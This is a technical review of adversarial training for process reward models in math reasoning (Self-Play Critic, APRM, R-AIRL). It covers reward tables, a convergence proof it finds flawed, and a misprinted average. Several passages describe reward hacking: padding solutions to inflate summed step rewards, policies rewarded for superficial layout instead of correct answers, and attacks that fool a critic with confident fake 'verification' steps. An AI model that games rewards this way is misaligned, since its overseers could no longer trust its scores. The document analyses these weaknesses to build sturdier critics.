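Prover-verifier games keep examples from older opponents in the verifier's data. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) describes APRM, which also replays errors from past generators but labels altered steps by comparing their text with a reference solution.

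### Different changes on different tests

Chen and colleagues also report recall separately for correct and wrong steps on two other datasets. Recall on correct steps is the share that the critic approves. The PRM800K test contains 1,341 pairs of steps from the same kind of data used to prepare both models. The team also tested 1,542 steps from DeltaBench, which contains much longer reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ.

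| Critic | PRM800K, correct steps | PRM800K, wrong steps | DeltaBench, correct steps | DeltaBench, wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After fine-tuning | 67.8 | 74.2 | 45.9 | 64.0 |
| After round 1 | 59.4 | 86.1 | 68.4 | 49.3 |
| After round 2 | 74.8 | 76.9 | 68.2 | 52.8 |

On PRM800K, average recall rose from 71.0% to 72.8% after the first round and to 75.8% after the second. The first round mainly made the critic stricter, so it caught many more wrong steps but also rejected more correct ones. The second round reversed most of the gain in recall on wrong steps but raised recall on correct steps above its starting level.

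On DeltaBench, average recall rose from 54.9% to 60.5%, entirely because the critic accepted more correct steps. Recall on wrong steps fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, so the final critic missed almost half of the errors. The first critic barely distinguished wrong steps from correct ones, rejecting 64% of the wrong steps and 54% of the correct ones. The final critic rejected 53% and 32%, which widened the gap from about 10 points to 21.

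The two kinds of mistake harm policy training differently. If used as a reward, the final critic would discourage fewer valid steps in this kind of reasoning than the first critic, but it would approve more invalid ones. An average that weights both kinds of mistake equally doesn't show this change.

The labelling rule may be part of the reason. Models that write long solutions often correct themselves, and SPC's training data excludes errors from which a solver recovered. The solvers in the game wrote short solutions, so the unfamiliar format could also matter. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

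The critic could also learn to recognise the generator's style instead of its errors, because the generator writes all the wrong steps in the game and the solvers write the correct ones. Kirchner and colleagues suspected a similar problem under one of their reward rules, where the helpful and sneaky provers seemed to drift into different styles that revealed which solutions were wrong. SPC's gains on ProcessBench, where no generator inserted the errors, show that its critic learned more than the generator's style.

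Even so, inserted errors can be a poor substitute for a model's own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models to notice and correct errors inserted into their reasoning. The inserted errors covered the overall range of real ones, yet the models learned to reliably correct only the inserted ones. The study used supervised training and asked models to correct themselves, so it doesn't contradict SPC's results. But it shows why a high win rate against a generator can't replace a test on a policy's latest mistakes.

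### Guiding a fixed solver

Chen and colleagues used the final critic to guide solvers at test time. The critic judges each step as the solver writes it. If the critic rejects a step, the solver tries again, up to five times, before moving on. They also combined this search with a majority vote over five solutions.

| Solver | Test | Alone | With SPC | Vote of five | Vote of five with SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
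| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 47.0 | 54.5 | 55.6 | 62.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 4.3 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 78.0 | 83.0 | 82.0 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 14.4 | 17.7 | 16.7 | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 87.7 | 92.3 | 92.2 | 94.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 53.8 | 52.6 | 70.0 | 73.3 |

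On MATH-500, SPC improved every solver's accuracy, with and without voting. The AIME results are less certain because the test has only 30 problems. The Qwen solver's increase from 16.7% to 23.3% is two more correct answers, and the distilled R1 solver's increase from 70.0% to 73.3% is one.

A frozen PRM trained on PRM800K, combined with voting, also reached 73.3% with the R1 solver. On MATH-500, SPC with voting beat that combination by 0.6 to 2.4 points. However, the PRM scored finished solutions, while SPC let the solver rewrite rejected steps while solving. Part of SPC's lead could come from those extra attempts.

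The search results include only the final critic, so they don't show whether the adversarial rounds made it better at guiding search than the fine-tuned critic it started from.

Without voting, SPC did not improve the distilled R1 solver's accuracy on AIME 2024, which was 53.8% without the critic and 52.6% with it. This solver writes the kind of long reasoning found in DeltaBench. If the critic rejected 32% of the solver's correct steps, as it did on DeltaBench, the solver would have to rewrite about six steps of a correct 20-step solution.

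## APRM: adversarial training of a process reward model as a two-player game

In Self-Play Critic, the first attempt at a second round made the critic worse, apparently because it had become too strong for the generator. APRM (Adversarially Trained PRMs) uses much shorter turns. Juneja and colleagues train one model for five gradient steps while the other stays frozen, then switch, so neither changes much before the other is updated. Both models start from Llama-3.1-8B and have the same roles as in Self-Play Critic.

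APRM's stated aim is to keep a critic from falling behind as the model it judges improves. But during the game, the critic trains only against the generator that writes errors. No reasoning policy is involved until the critic's training is over.

### Rewards, turns and replay

An automatic check decides whether each altered step is really wrong. The rewards depend on that label and on the critic's verdict:

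| Altered step | Critic's verdict | Generator's reward | Critic's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The two rewards don't add up to the same number in every row, and in the last row both players lose. This makes it a general-sum game, unlike a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. The difference matters for the convergence theorem below.

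Self-Play Critic gives its generator −1 for an error that the critic catches, the same as for a harmless change. In APRM a caught error earns 0, so a real error always scores higher than a harmless change. But the penalty for harmless changes also makes subtle changes risky, because they may not introduce an error. Suppose a subtle change introduces an error 60% of the time and the critic misses half of those errors. The average reward is 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4, or −0.1, which is worse than the 0 for an obvious error that the critic always catches.

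Half of the critic's training data are correct steps from reference solutions to the MATH problems. With this split, a critic that gives every step the same verdict gets an average reward of zero, so it gains nothing from the kind of one-sided guessing seen in RL Tango's verifier.

The other half are errors from the current generator and earlier versions of it. One example shows how these errors change. A die has the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 on its faces. If the first roll is odd, all the odd numbers double, and if it is even, all the even numbers halve. The task is to find the probability of a 2 on the second roll.

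- At step 500, the generator miscounted the odd faces.
- At step 1,000, it doubled every number after an odd roll.
- At step 3,000, it correctly worked out that the chance of a 2 is 1/3 after an odd roll and 1/6 after an even one, but then took the plain average, 1/4.

The first roll is odd only a third of the time, so the right answer is 1/3 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/6, or 2/9.

A critic trained only on the newest errors could forget how to catch a miscount, and the generator could then go back to miscounting. Replaying old errors prevents this cycle but leaves less room for new errors. If the replay drew evenly from the current generator and nine earlier versions, only 5% of the critic's data would come from the current one. The ablations don't remove replay, so they don't measure its contribution.

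### Deciding whether a step is really wrong

Self-Play Critic tests an altered step by sampling continuations from it. APRM instead runs a program that compares the altered step with the reference step. This takes much less compute and doesn't discard an error just because a solver could recover from it.

The program first checks that the altered step is similar but not identical to the original. The altered step must be between half and twice as long as the original, and at most 35% of it may differ, measured by edit distance (the number of characters inserted, deleted or replaced). The program then tests, where possible, whether the mathematical expressions in the two steps are equal and whether they give the same values for sample inputs. It also looks for illegal operations, unmet conditions of theorems and inconsistent units. Finally, it compares names, numbers and operations.

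A correct step can differ from the reference in all of these respects. Take the equation 2x + 6 = 10 and these two steps:

- Reference: "Subtracting 6 from both sides of 2x + 6 = 10 gives 2x = 4."
- Altered: "Dividing by 2 on both sides of 2x + 6 = 10 gives x + 3 = 5."

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Edit distance | About 32%, within the limit |
| Shared numbers and operators | About 58%, within the allowed range of 50–95% |
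| Expressions (left side minus right side) | 2x − 4 and x − 2, not equal |
| Values for sample inputs | Different for every x except 2 |
| Order of operations | Subtraction first in one, division first in the other |

Both steps are valid and lead to x = 2. If the program counts any different expression as wrong, it will label the division as an error. A critic that correctly accepts the division then gets −1 and the generator gets +1. Enough labels like this would teach the critic to reject any departure from the reference solution, including a policy's valid approach.

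The rule printed in the paper's appendix is too lenient. It counts a step as wrong only if the step fails every check, which would require an illegal operation, an unmet theorem condition and a unit error all at once. "8 + 8 = 17" would therefore count as correct.

The program that produced the training labels was presumably less strict. The die example also suggests that the printed rule isn't exactly the one in use. The altered step at 3,000 has about 380 characters, while the correct step listed with it has about 210. The extra characters alone make up more than 40% of the altered step, above the 35% limit.

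The lucky cancellation in solution B to the 16/64 problem is also hard for this kind of check to detect. Striking out the sixes gives 1/4, the same value as the reference step, so comparing the results misses the error, and only the check for illegal operations could catch it.

APRM's trained critic did catch one error of this type. A solution evaluated (x⁵ − 1)/(x − 1) at x = 1 by cancelling x − 1 and got 5. The cancellation is invalid there because it divides by zero. The critic rejected the step, while a PRM trained with the older method ReST-MCTS accepted it. This is a single selected example, so it doesn't show how often the critic catches such errors.

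### The convergence theorem

Juneja and colleagues argue that the game has a unique Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone, and that training approaches it quickly. Each player maximises its average reward with two added terms:

objective = reward − τ × KL(policy, starting policy) + c_H × entropy(policy)

The KL term penalises a player for moving away from its starting policy. The entropy term rewards it for spreading probability over many outputs. Together they make each player's objective strongly concave in that player's policy, meaning that when the opponent's policy is fixed, the objective curves downwards everywhere and has a single peak.

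For training, the team uses optimistic gradient descent-ascent (OGDA), an optimiser designed for games. In a game, ordinary gradient steps can send the players round in circles, because each one responds to where the other has just been. OGDA corrects for this with the previous gradient:

new strategies = old strategies − learning rate × (2 × current gradient − previous gradient)

The gradient here combines both players' gradients, with signs chosen so that each player's own objective rises. Under the theorem, OGDA converges to the unique equilibrium at a geometric rate if this combined gradient is strongly monotone and doesn't change too abruptly. Strong monotonicity roughly means that gradient steps from any two different pairs of strategies would always bring the pairs closer together.

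The project page's argument for strong monotonicity is flawed because it relies on each player's concavity, which doesn't imply it in a general-sum game. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) notes that every monotone game is concave, but not every concave game is monotone.

A game in which each player picks one number shows why:

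first player's payoff = −τx²/2 + cxy

second player's payoff = −τy²/2 + cxy

Each payoff is strongly concave in the player's own number for any positive τ. The gradients are cy − τx and cx − τy. If both players start at the same nonzero number s, both gradients equal (c − τ)s. If c is larger than τ, both numbers therefore move away from zero, even though zero is an equilibrium. With τ = 1, c = 2 and a learning rate of 0.1, OGDA moves both players from 0.1 to 0.11 and then to 0.122. If the numbers must stay between −1 and 1, the game has three equilibria: both players at −1, both at 0, or both at 1.

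Changing the sign of cxy in the second payoff makes the players' interaction zero-sum. The interaction terms then cancel in the monotonicity test, so the game is strongly monotone however large c is. *Bandit Learning in Convex Non-Strictly Monotone Games* (2020) states that a game can be monotone only if each player's cost is convex in its own action, but that this condition is sufficient only in special cases such as zero-sum games.

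APRM's argument draws on earlier work on preference learning, including *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), in which two policies compete to write the response that a preference model favours. That paper's proof covers a simplified setting without neural networks. The policies' chances of winning always add up to 1, and the KL penalty gives this constant-sum game a unique equilibrium, as *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains. APRM's rewards have no constant sum, so the result doesn't carry over.

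Strong enough regularisation could still make the theorem hold, as τ > c does in the two-number game. *DICE* (2026) proves that, for teams of language-model agents, the equilibrium is unique and training converges geometrically if the entropy weight is large enough to outweigh the agents' influence on one another. APRM sets both τ and c_H to 0.01, while its rewards range from −1 to +1.

A reduced version of APRM's own game fails the test at these settings. Let p be the chance that an altered step is really wrong, and suppose that the critic can't tell steps apart and accepts each one with probability a. With half of the steps taken from reference solutions, the average rewards are:

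generator's reward = pa − (1 − p)

critic's reward = (1 − p)(2a − 1)

At p = a = 0.5, the regularisation gives each player's objective a curvature of 0.08, while the players' effects on each other average 0.5. The game is not strongly monotone there, because the curvature would have to exceed that average. In this small game, doubling the generator's learning rate would make the cross effects cancel, but a similar fix may not exist for two models with eight billion parameters each.

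The theorem also doesn't fully cover the actual training. The objectives are concave in the players' probabilities but not in the network weights, which are what training changes. *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria* (2020) proves that even zero-sum games can lack an equilibrium when an image-generating network is trained against a second network. Juneja's team also updates the players in alternation, whereas the theorem assumes simultaneous updates. In its conclusion, the team writes that its analysis established convergence, but it calls for further work to understand large-scale training.

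According to a second proof in the appendix, the generator can't collapse to a few kinds of error, because the regularised optimum gives every possible output some probability. But this probability can be extremely small. If the weights of 0.01 apply to whole steps, an advantage of 1 in average reward makes an output about 5 × 10²¹ (e⁵⁰) times as likely as an alternative that would otherwise be equally likely. Even an advantage of 0.1 makes it about 150 times as likely. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether the generator keeps its variety.

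### The effect of each component

The ablations measure how well critics trained with different versions of the game guide GPT-OSS-20B at test time. The last row adds the ReST-MCTS critic, which was trained on a fixed dataset collected through tree search.

| Critic | MATH-500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRM | 91.0 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 85.2 |
| APRM without the entropy term | 86.4 | 69.4 | 85.5 | 80.9 |
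| APRM without OGDA | 84.6 | 67.9 | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| APRM without either | 83.6 | 67.2 | 82.8 | 78.4 |
| ReST-MCTS | 91.0 | 68.3 | 84.7 | 82.3 |

Without both components, the adversarial critic scored below the ReST-MCTS critic on all three tests. Adversarial training alone therefore isn't enough to produce a better critic, and it can produce a worse one if the game is unstable.

Each component also helps more when the other is present. The entropy term adds 4.3 points with OGDA but only 0.8 without it, and OGDA adds 6.0 points with the entropy term and 2.5 without it. This fits the idea that both stabilise the game, but it isn't evidence for the theorem, since an optimiser can reduce cycling without being guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

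Juneja et al. also varied the sizes of the generator and the critic. Accuracy rose by about 3.8 points overall when both went from 8 to 13 billion parameters, and enlarging the generator helped more than enlarging the critic. They suggest that larger generators produce a wider range of errors.

However, the smaller model is Llama-3.1-8B and the larger one is Llama-2-13B, an older-generation model that is generally weaker at mathematics. The benefit could therefore come from pairing two different models, which may make different mistakes, rather than from their sizes. Comparing two sizes from the same generation would separate these explanations.

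### Errors the generator never wrote

The trained critic repeatedly missed errors in which a solver used a theorem whose conditions didn't hold. In one case, a solver had to prove that a/(1 + a²) + b/(1 + b²) + c/(1 + c²) is at most 3/2 for positive numbers that add up to 3. It applied Jensen's inequality, which requires the function x/(1 + x²) to be concave. The critic accepted the proof, although the function is concave only up to √3 and one of the numbers can be larger. The claim is still true, because 1 + a² is at least 2a and each term is therefore at most 1/2.

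In the other case, the solver had to decide whether a series converges:

sum of (−1)^⌊√n⌋ / √n, for n = 1, 2, 3, …

Here ⌊√n⌋ is √n rounded down. The solver used the alternating series test, which requires the signs to alternate from one term to the next, but in this series they change only when n reaches a square number. The critic accepted this step too.

The paper's comment on this example, that the series converges conditionally, is also wrong. Consecutive terms with the same sign form longer and longer blocks, and each block adds up to about 2 in absolute value. The first three blocks add up to 2.28, 2.09 and 2.04. The running total therefore keeps swinging by about 2, so the series diverges.

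Juneja's team suspects that the generator struggles to write this kind of error, perhaps because it is too small. The labelling program may be another cause. Checking a theorem's conditions automatically is difficult, and if the program labels a step that violates them as correct, the generator gets a reward of −1. The game would then train the generator to avoid the errors that the critic needs to be trained on.

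Replay can't help here, because it only repeats errors that some version of the generator has already written. Shihab and Afrin (2026) examine this limit in general terms in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, which cites APRM and declines to treat adversarial training alone as evidence of robustness. They prove that repairing a given share of failure types can limit the average damage but doesn't guarantee any limit on the damage from the worst type left. In their simulation with 576 failure types, after they had repaired 96% of the types, the worst remaining failure still had 62% of the original maximum severity.

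Shihab and Afrin also attacked a real critic, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, by changing correct answers to wrong ones and padding the solutions with confident "verification" steps. They fine-tuned the critic on the successful attacks and then searched for new ones. The share of attacks that raised the score fell from 14.8% to between 3.7% and 7.4%, depending on the version of the fine-tuning. The largest increase in score fell less, from 0.333 to between 0.177 and 0.212. Searching for new attacks on APRM in this way, or with the gradient search that Tiwari and colleagues ran on fixed PRMs, would show more about its weaknesses than its win rate against its own generator does.

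### Guiding solvers larger than the critic

Most of APRM's tests use the finished critic to guide fixed solvers, the largest of which has 15 times as many parameters as the critic. The table gives simple averages of the scores on five benchmarks, along with the average the paper reports for ReST-MCTS. Tree of Thoughts is a prompting method that explores several partial solutions without a trained critic.

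| Solver | Tree of Thoughts | ReST-MCTS | APRM | Printed average for ReST-MCTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 49.8 | 51.0 | 52.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.6 | 80.3 | 83.2 | 82.3 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 77.8 | 79.9 | 81.8 | 72.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.8 | 80.7 | 83.3 | 81.7 |

The paper prints an average of 72.6 for the ReST-MCTS critic with Gemma-3-27B, but the five scores behind that figure average 79.9. The printed figure supports one of the paper's main claims, that critics trained on fixed data stop working as solvers get larger. By the printed averages, ReST-MCTS beat Tree of Thoughts by 1.6 points with Gemma-3-12B and lost to it by 7.6 points with Gemma-3-27B. An average of 79.9 puts ReST-MCTS 2.2 points ahead with the larger model.

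The printed average for ReST-MCTS, 72.6, is probably a misprint. The other printed averages differ from simple averages mainly because the paper seems to pool all the questions, so longer tests count for more. The prompting methods' scores are consistent with tests of 250, 250, 236, 83 and 30 questions. Weighting the scores by these sizes reproduces most of the printed averages, including 85.2 for APRM and 80.2 for Tree of Thoughts with Gemma-3-27B, but it gives 82.6 for ReST-MCTS, exactly ten points above the printed figure.

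Juneja and colleagues presented the paper at ICML in 2026, and their conference page doesn't correct the number. Their project page still describes conventional PRMs as losing their benefit with larger solvers.

The correction also shrinks APRM's average lead over ReST-MCTS across the four solvers, from the 3.4 points in the abstract to 2.3. The lead is largest on OlympiadBench, at 5.2 points. On JEEBench, a set of Indian engineering entrance problems, it is 3.1 points, not the 5.3 the paper reports. On MATH-500, APRM never beat ReST-MCTS and trailed it by almost a point on average, even though APRM's correct training steps came from the same family of problems.

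The claim that APRM's own critic stays useful with larger solvers has better support. Its lead over Tree of Thoughts was 3.1 points with the smallest solver and 3.6, 4.1 and 4.4 with the larger ones. An 8-billion-parameter critic can evidently help a much stronger solver find right answers. But the solvers also differ in design, and size doesn't reliably indicate skill, since GPT-OSS-20B scored higher than Gemma-3-27B with simple majority voting.

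Results on SciBench, a set of university-level science problems, show that the gains from APRM's critic are less consistent than the project page suggests. With GPT-OSS-20B, the critic led ReST-MCTS by little more than a point. With Gemma-3-12B, it scored 43.2, ahead of ReST-MCTS at 41.8 but behind Tree of Thoughts at 47.6.

These tests measure final answers, so they don't show how accurately the critic judges the larger solvers' steps. On a subset of PRM800K, a dataset of solutions whose steps people labelled, APRM had the best accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score of the critics compared. But an older model wrote those solutions, and they may contain simpler mistakes than a 120-billion-parameter solver makes.

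A fixed solver also doesn't learn from the critic's scores. A stronger solver resembles a later stage of a policy's training in one respect, because its errors are less familiar to the critic. But it doesn't become more likely to repeat a mistake that scored well, so it doesn't learn to exploit the critic's weaknesses.

### Training a policy with the finished critic

In one experiment, the team did train a policy, fine-tuning Gemma-3-12B on MATH problems using GRPO with 16 sampled solutions per problem. Two runs used a PRM and added its scores to the outcome reward.

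| Reward | MATH-500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 76.8 | 43.2 | 35.6 |
| Outcome check | 80.0 | 48.2 | 40.0 |
| Outcome check and ReST-MCTS critic | 83.0 | 51.6 | 43.2 |
| Outcome check and APRM critic | 86.8 | 58.6 | 48.0 |

APRM's critic improved on the outcome check by 6.8 to 10.4 points on these tests and also led on the AIME and AMC problems. The first row repeats the scores that the paper lists elsewhere for majority voting, so if the trained policies gave single answers, the table understates how much they improved over the starting model. This doesn't affect the comparison among the three trained policies.

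The appendix describes both critics as already trained before this experiment and lists settings only for updating Gemma, so APRM's critic was frozen while the policy changed. Its advantage over the ReST-MCTS critic suggests that training a critic adversarially before freezing it can make it a better reward. The experiment doesn't test whether continuing the adversarial training would keep the critic accurate on the policy's new solutions.

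The ranking of the two critics on MATH-500 also depended on how they were used. Gemma-3-12B scored 81.4% when guided at test time by the ReST-MCTS critic and 80.0% when guided by APRM's. When the critics were used as part of a training reward, APRM's did better by 3.8 points.

The team added up the critic's probabilities over all the steps and gave the total to the whole solution, rather than crediting each step separately. Cheng and colleagues blame this kind of sum for reward hacking through padding, and the outcome reward may be too small to offset it. For example, a correct solution with five steps at 0.9 would get 5.5, including 1 for the right answer, while a wrong one with seven steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 would get 6.4.

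Accuracy rose anyway, so padding didn't become the dominant strategy during these runs. This can't be credited to adversarial training, because the policy trained with the ReST-MCTS critic improved under the same summed reward. The outcome check may have been enough to keep both policies from relying on padding, or training may have ended before either policy learned to exploit it.

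## Step rewards learned by telling expert reasoning from the policy's own

APRM's critic trains against a generator that writes errors on purpose. Another design uses the reasoning policy as the critic's opponent instead. The critic learns to score expert solutions above the policy's, and the policy learns to raise its own score. The two updates alternate, so the critic always has recent policy text to learn from. In the design's pure form, the critic's labels depend only on whether each solution came from an expert or the policy, so training needs neither step labels nor an answer check.

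*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) introduced this kind of training for simulated physical control tasks. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapted it to language models with a method called R-AIRL, short for Reasoning Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning. Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward from examples of good behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward.

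### From a gap in scores to a token reward

R-AIRL assumes that the experts do well under some unknown reward. A plausible reward should then give their solutions a higher average score than the policy's:

gap = average score of expert solutions − average score of the policy's solutions

The critic adjusts its scores to widen the gap between the experts' average score and the policy's, and the policy changes its solutions to narrow it. The experts' average doesn't depend on the policy, so the policy can narrow the gap only by raising its own average, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

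Widening the gap directly has no natural stopping point, because doubling every score doubles the gap. R-AIRL therefore trains the critic as a classifier. Let D be the critic's probability that a token, read together with the text before it, belongs to a good solution:

loss = −(average of log D over good solutions) − (average of log(1 − D) over bad solutions)

The paper's printed formula lacks the first minus sign, which would push D towards zero for all text. The token reward is the log-odds:

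token reward = log D − log(1 − D)

Suppose all expert text is labeled good and all policy text bad. If a passage is three times as common in expert solutions as in the policy's, the loss is lowest at D = 3/4, and the reward is log 3, or about 1.10. An ideal critic's reward for a passage is thus the log of the ratio of its frequency in expert solutions to its frequency in the policy's. *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2022) gives the same formula for training robots.

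R-AIRL's critic can score every token (dense), every 15th token (interval) or only the last token (sparse). Tokens without a score take the next available score. The method then averages the rewards over each solution, compares the averages within a group as GRPO does, and gives every token in a solution the same advantage. The policy therefore receives no separate credit for individual steps, even though the dense and interval critics score partial solutions.

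### How a critic can win on layout

The loss doesn't specify which differences between the experts and the policy matter. Suppose the experts number their steps and are always right, while the policy writes plain paragraphs and is right half the time. A critic that uses only correctness labels all the expert solutions and half the policy's as expert, so it is 75% accurate on an even mix, while one that uses only numbering is 100% accurate.

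Suppose the policy starts numbering some of its solutions to the 16/64 problem. A is the correct solution from earlier, and C is the one that ends in 1/6. The layout critic gives numbered text a D of 0.9 and plain text a D of 0.1.

| Policy's solution | Correct | Numbered | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, plain | Yes | No | −2.20 | −1 |
| A, numbered | Yes | Yes | +2.20 | +1 |
| C, plain | No | No | −2.20 | −1 |
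| C, numbered | No | Yes | +2.20 | +1 |

Training reinforces the wrong numbered solution and discourages the right plain one. Once the policy numbers everything, numbering no longer helps the critic tell its solutions from the experts'. Correct solutions are then twice as common among the experts as in the policy's output, so an ideal critic would give them a reward of log 2, or 0.69, and wrong ones a very negative reward. Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, expect this progression from superficial cues to deeper ones if the critic is capable enough. It can stall if the policy never happens to produce the experts' layout, or if the critic can always use another cue of tone or length.

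Fanconi and colleagues change the labels rather than wait for the cues to disappear. They label a policy solution good if its final answer matches the expert's. They also corrupt expert solutions, for example by changing a number or flipping an operator, and label the results bad.

| Training text | Numbered | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Expert solution | Yes | Good |
| Policy solution with the expert's answer | No | Good |
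| Policy solution with another answer | No | Bad |
| Corrupted expert solution | Yes | Bad |

If the four groups are equally large, numbering now predicts the label only half the time.

The team tested these changes with Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K. With labels based only on authorship, the policy reached 31% accuracy. Matching answers raised this to 56%, and adding the corruptions did not change it. The corruptions did make the critic better at judging whole solutions. The chance that it scored a random correct solution above a random wrong one was 62% with authorship labels, 77% with matched answers and 85% with all the corruptions. The correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47 and then 0.54, while the correlation between reward and format fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with all the corruptions.

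Most of the gain in policy accuracy therefore came from comparing answers. Fanconi and colleagues describe R-AIRL as free of external verifiers, but on GSM8K the expert's final answer is the known answer, so the outcome check has moved from the policy's reward to the critic's labels. This check also brings back a familiar weakness, because the lucky cancellation in solution B would count as good.

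### When the policy matches the experts

If the policy writes exactly like the experts, a critic trained on authorship labels cannot tell them apart, so the ideal D is 0.5 everywhere and every reward is zero. A real critic would still give slightly different scores, and GRPO would magnify the differences. Dividing by the group's standard deviation turns rewards of +0.01 and −0.01 into advantages of +1 and −1, so the policy keeps receiving full-sized updates based on noise.

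Matching the experts is also where this training is meant to end. Ho and Ermon prove that, without any restriction on the learned reward, the resulting policy takes each action in each situation exactly as often as the expert does. A policy that should surpass its experts faces a reward that pulls it back. Suppose the experts are right 80% of the time, the policy has reached 95%, and nothing else separates them:

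| Solution | Share among experts | Share in the policy's output | Ideal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 95% | log(0.80/0.95) = −0.17 |
| Wrong | 20% | 5% | log(0.20/0.05) = +1.39 |

A mistake has become a sign of expert authorship, so training would reward mistakes until the policy's accuracy fell back to 80%.

This limit doesn't apply to accuracy if every demonstration is correct, because a policy that matches the experts is then always right. It still applies to finding better methods than the experts used, and there are no demonstrations for problems that no expert has solved. R-AIRL's answer-based labels reduce the limit's effect, since they count a right answer as good whenever the expert's answer is also right. But when the expert is wrong, the critic learns to penalise a policy for getting the problem right.

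### R-AIRL's accuracy

Fanconi and colleagues trained three instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and MedReason (medical exam questions). They compared R-AIRL with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the expert solutions, and with reinforcement learning on the outcome check.

| Dataset and model | Fine-tuning | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Outcome check |
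|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
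| MedReason, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The best version of R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine rows. The gains on GSM8K are large, at 14 to 16 points. The other four gains are 1.7 to 2.5 points, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals, and they depend on picking the best of three versions after seeing the test scores. The outcome check scored highest in every row, 1.2 to 5.2 points above the best version of R-AIRL.

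The table doesn't include the models' results before training, and fine-tuning may have made some of them worse. In *Escaping the Verifier*, fine-tuning lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a math dataset from 44.2% to 42.3%. So part of R-AIRL's lead on GSM8K could reflect a weak baseline.

The sparse critic did best in six of the nine rows, although it scores only the last token and so judges the solution as a whole. These experiments include no frozen critic, so they don't show how much R-AIRL gained from updating its critic.

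### Locating errors and choosing solutions

The critic can also locate an error by finding where its reward drops most sharply from one scored token to the next. To test this, the team took correct GSM8K solutions and changed one operator or number in each.

| Critic's model | Dense, within 1 token (chance) | Dense, within 7 tokens (chance) | Interval, within 7 tokens (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
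| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6 (11.4) | 54.9 (31.3) | 65.5 (52.3) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.8 (12.1) | 80.6 (33.1) | 86.1 (56.0) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0 (11.7) | 70.3 (31.8) | 78.9 (52.9) |

The paper's headline figure of 86.1% is less impressive next to a chance rate of 56%. The dense critics' results within one token are stronger evidence. However, the test errors are changed operators and numbers, the same corruptions that the critic trained on. As with Self-Play Critic's inserted errors, success on them doesn't show that the critic can find the policy's own mistakes. The paper offers only selected examples of that.

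For reranking, the policy generated 16 solutions and the critic selected the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 combinations of model, dataset and critic. The largest gain, 17.4 points, came from the dense Qwen2.5-7B run on GSM8K, but that policy had failed, and reranking raised its accuracy only from 38.4% to 55.7%.

Majority voting is a harder baseline to beat. On GSM8K solutions from the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, the sparse critic added 8.1 points with three samples, while voting added 7.5. With 16 samples, the critic added 11.3 points and voting added 15.6. Weighting the votes by the critic's reward added 16.4, so the critic still helped a little.

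### Keeping the two models in balance

R-AIRL uses several devices to stabilise training:

- The critic trains alone for 250 steps before the policy starts.
- It then gets three updates for each policy update.
- It trains on a balanced mixture of good and bad solutions from the 50 most recent batches.
- The method clips extreme token rewards and averages rewards over each solution's length.
- A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting model.

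Clipping made little difference. With Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, accuracy ranged from 52% to 58% across six settings, and the run without clipping tied for the highest.

Dense rewards remained unstable despite these measures. In some runs, the learned reward rose but the policy's accuracy didn't. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the policy's reward noisier. They also warn that when the critic's accuracy falls to 50%, the policy may have matched the experts or the critic may have stopped working. Only the policy's accuracy on the task shows which happened.

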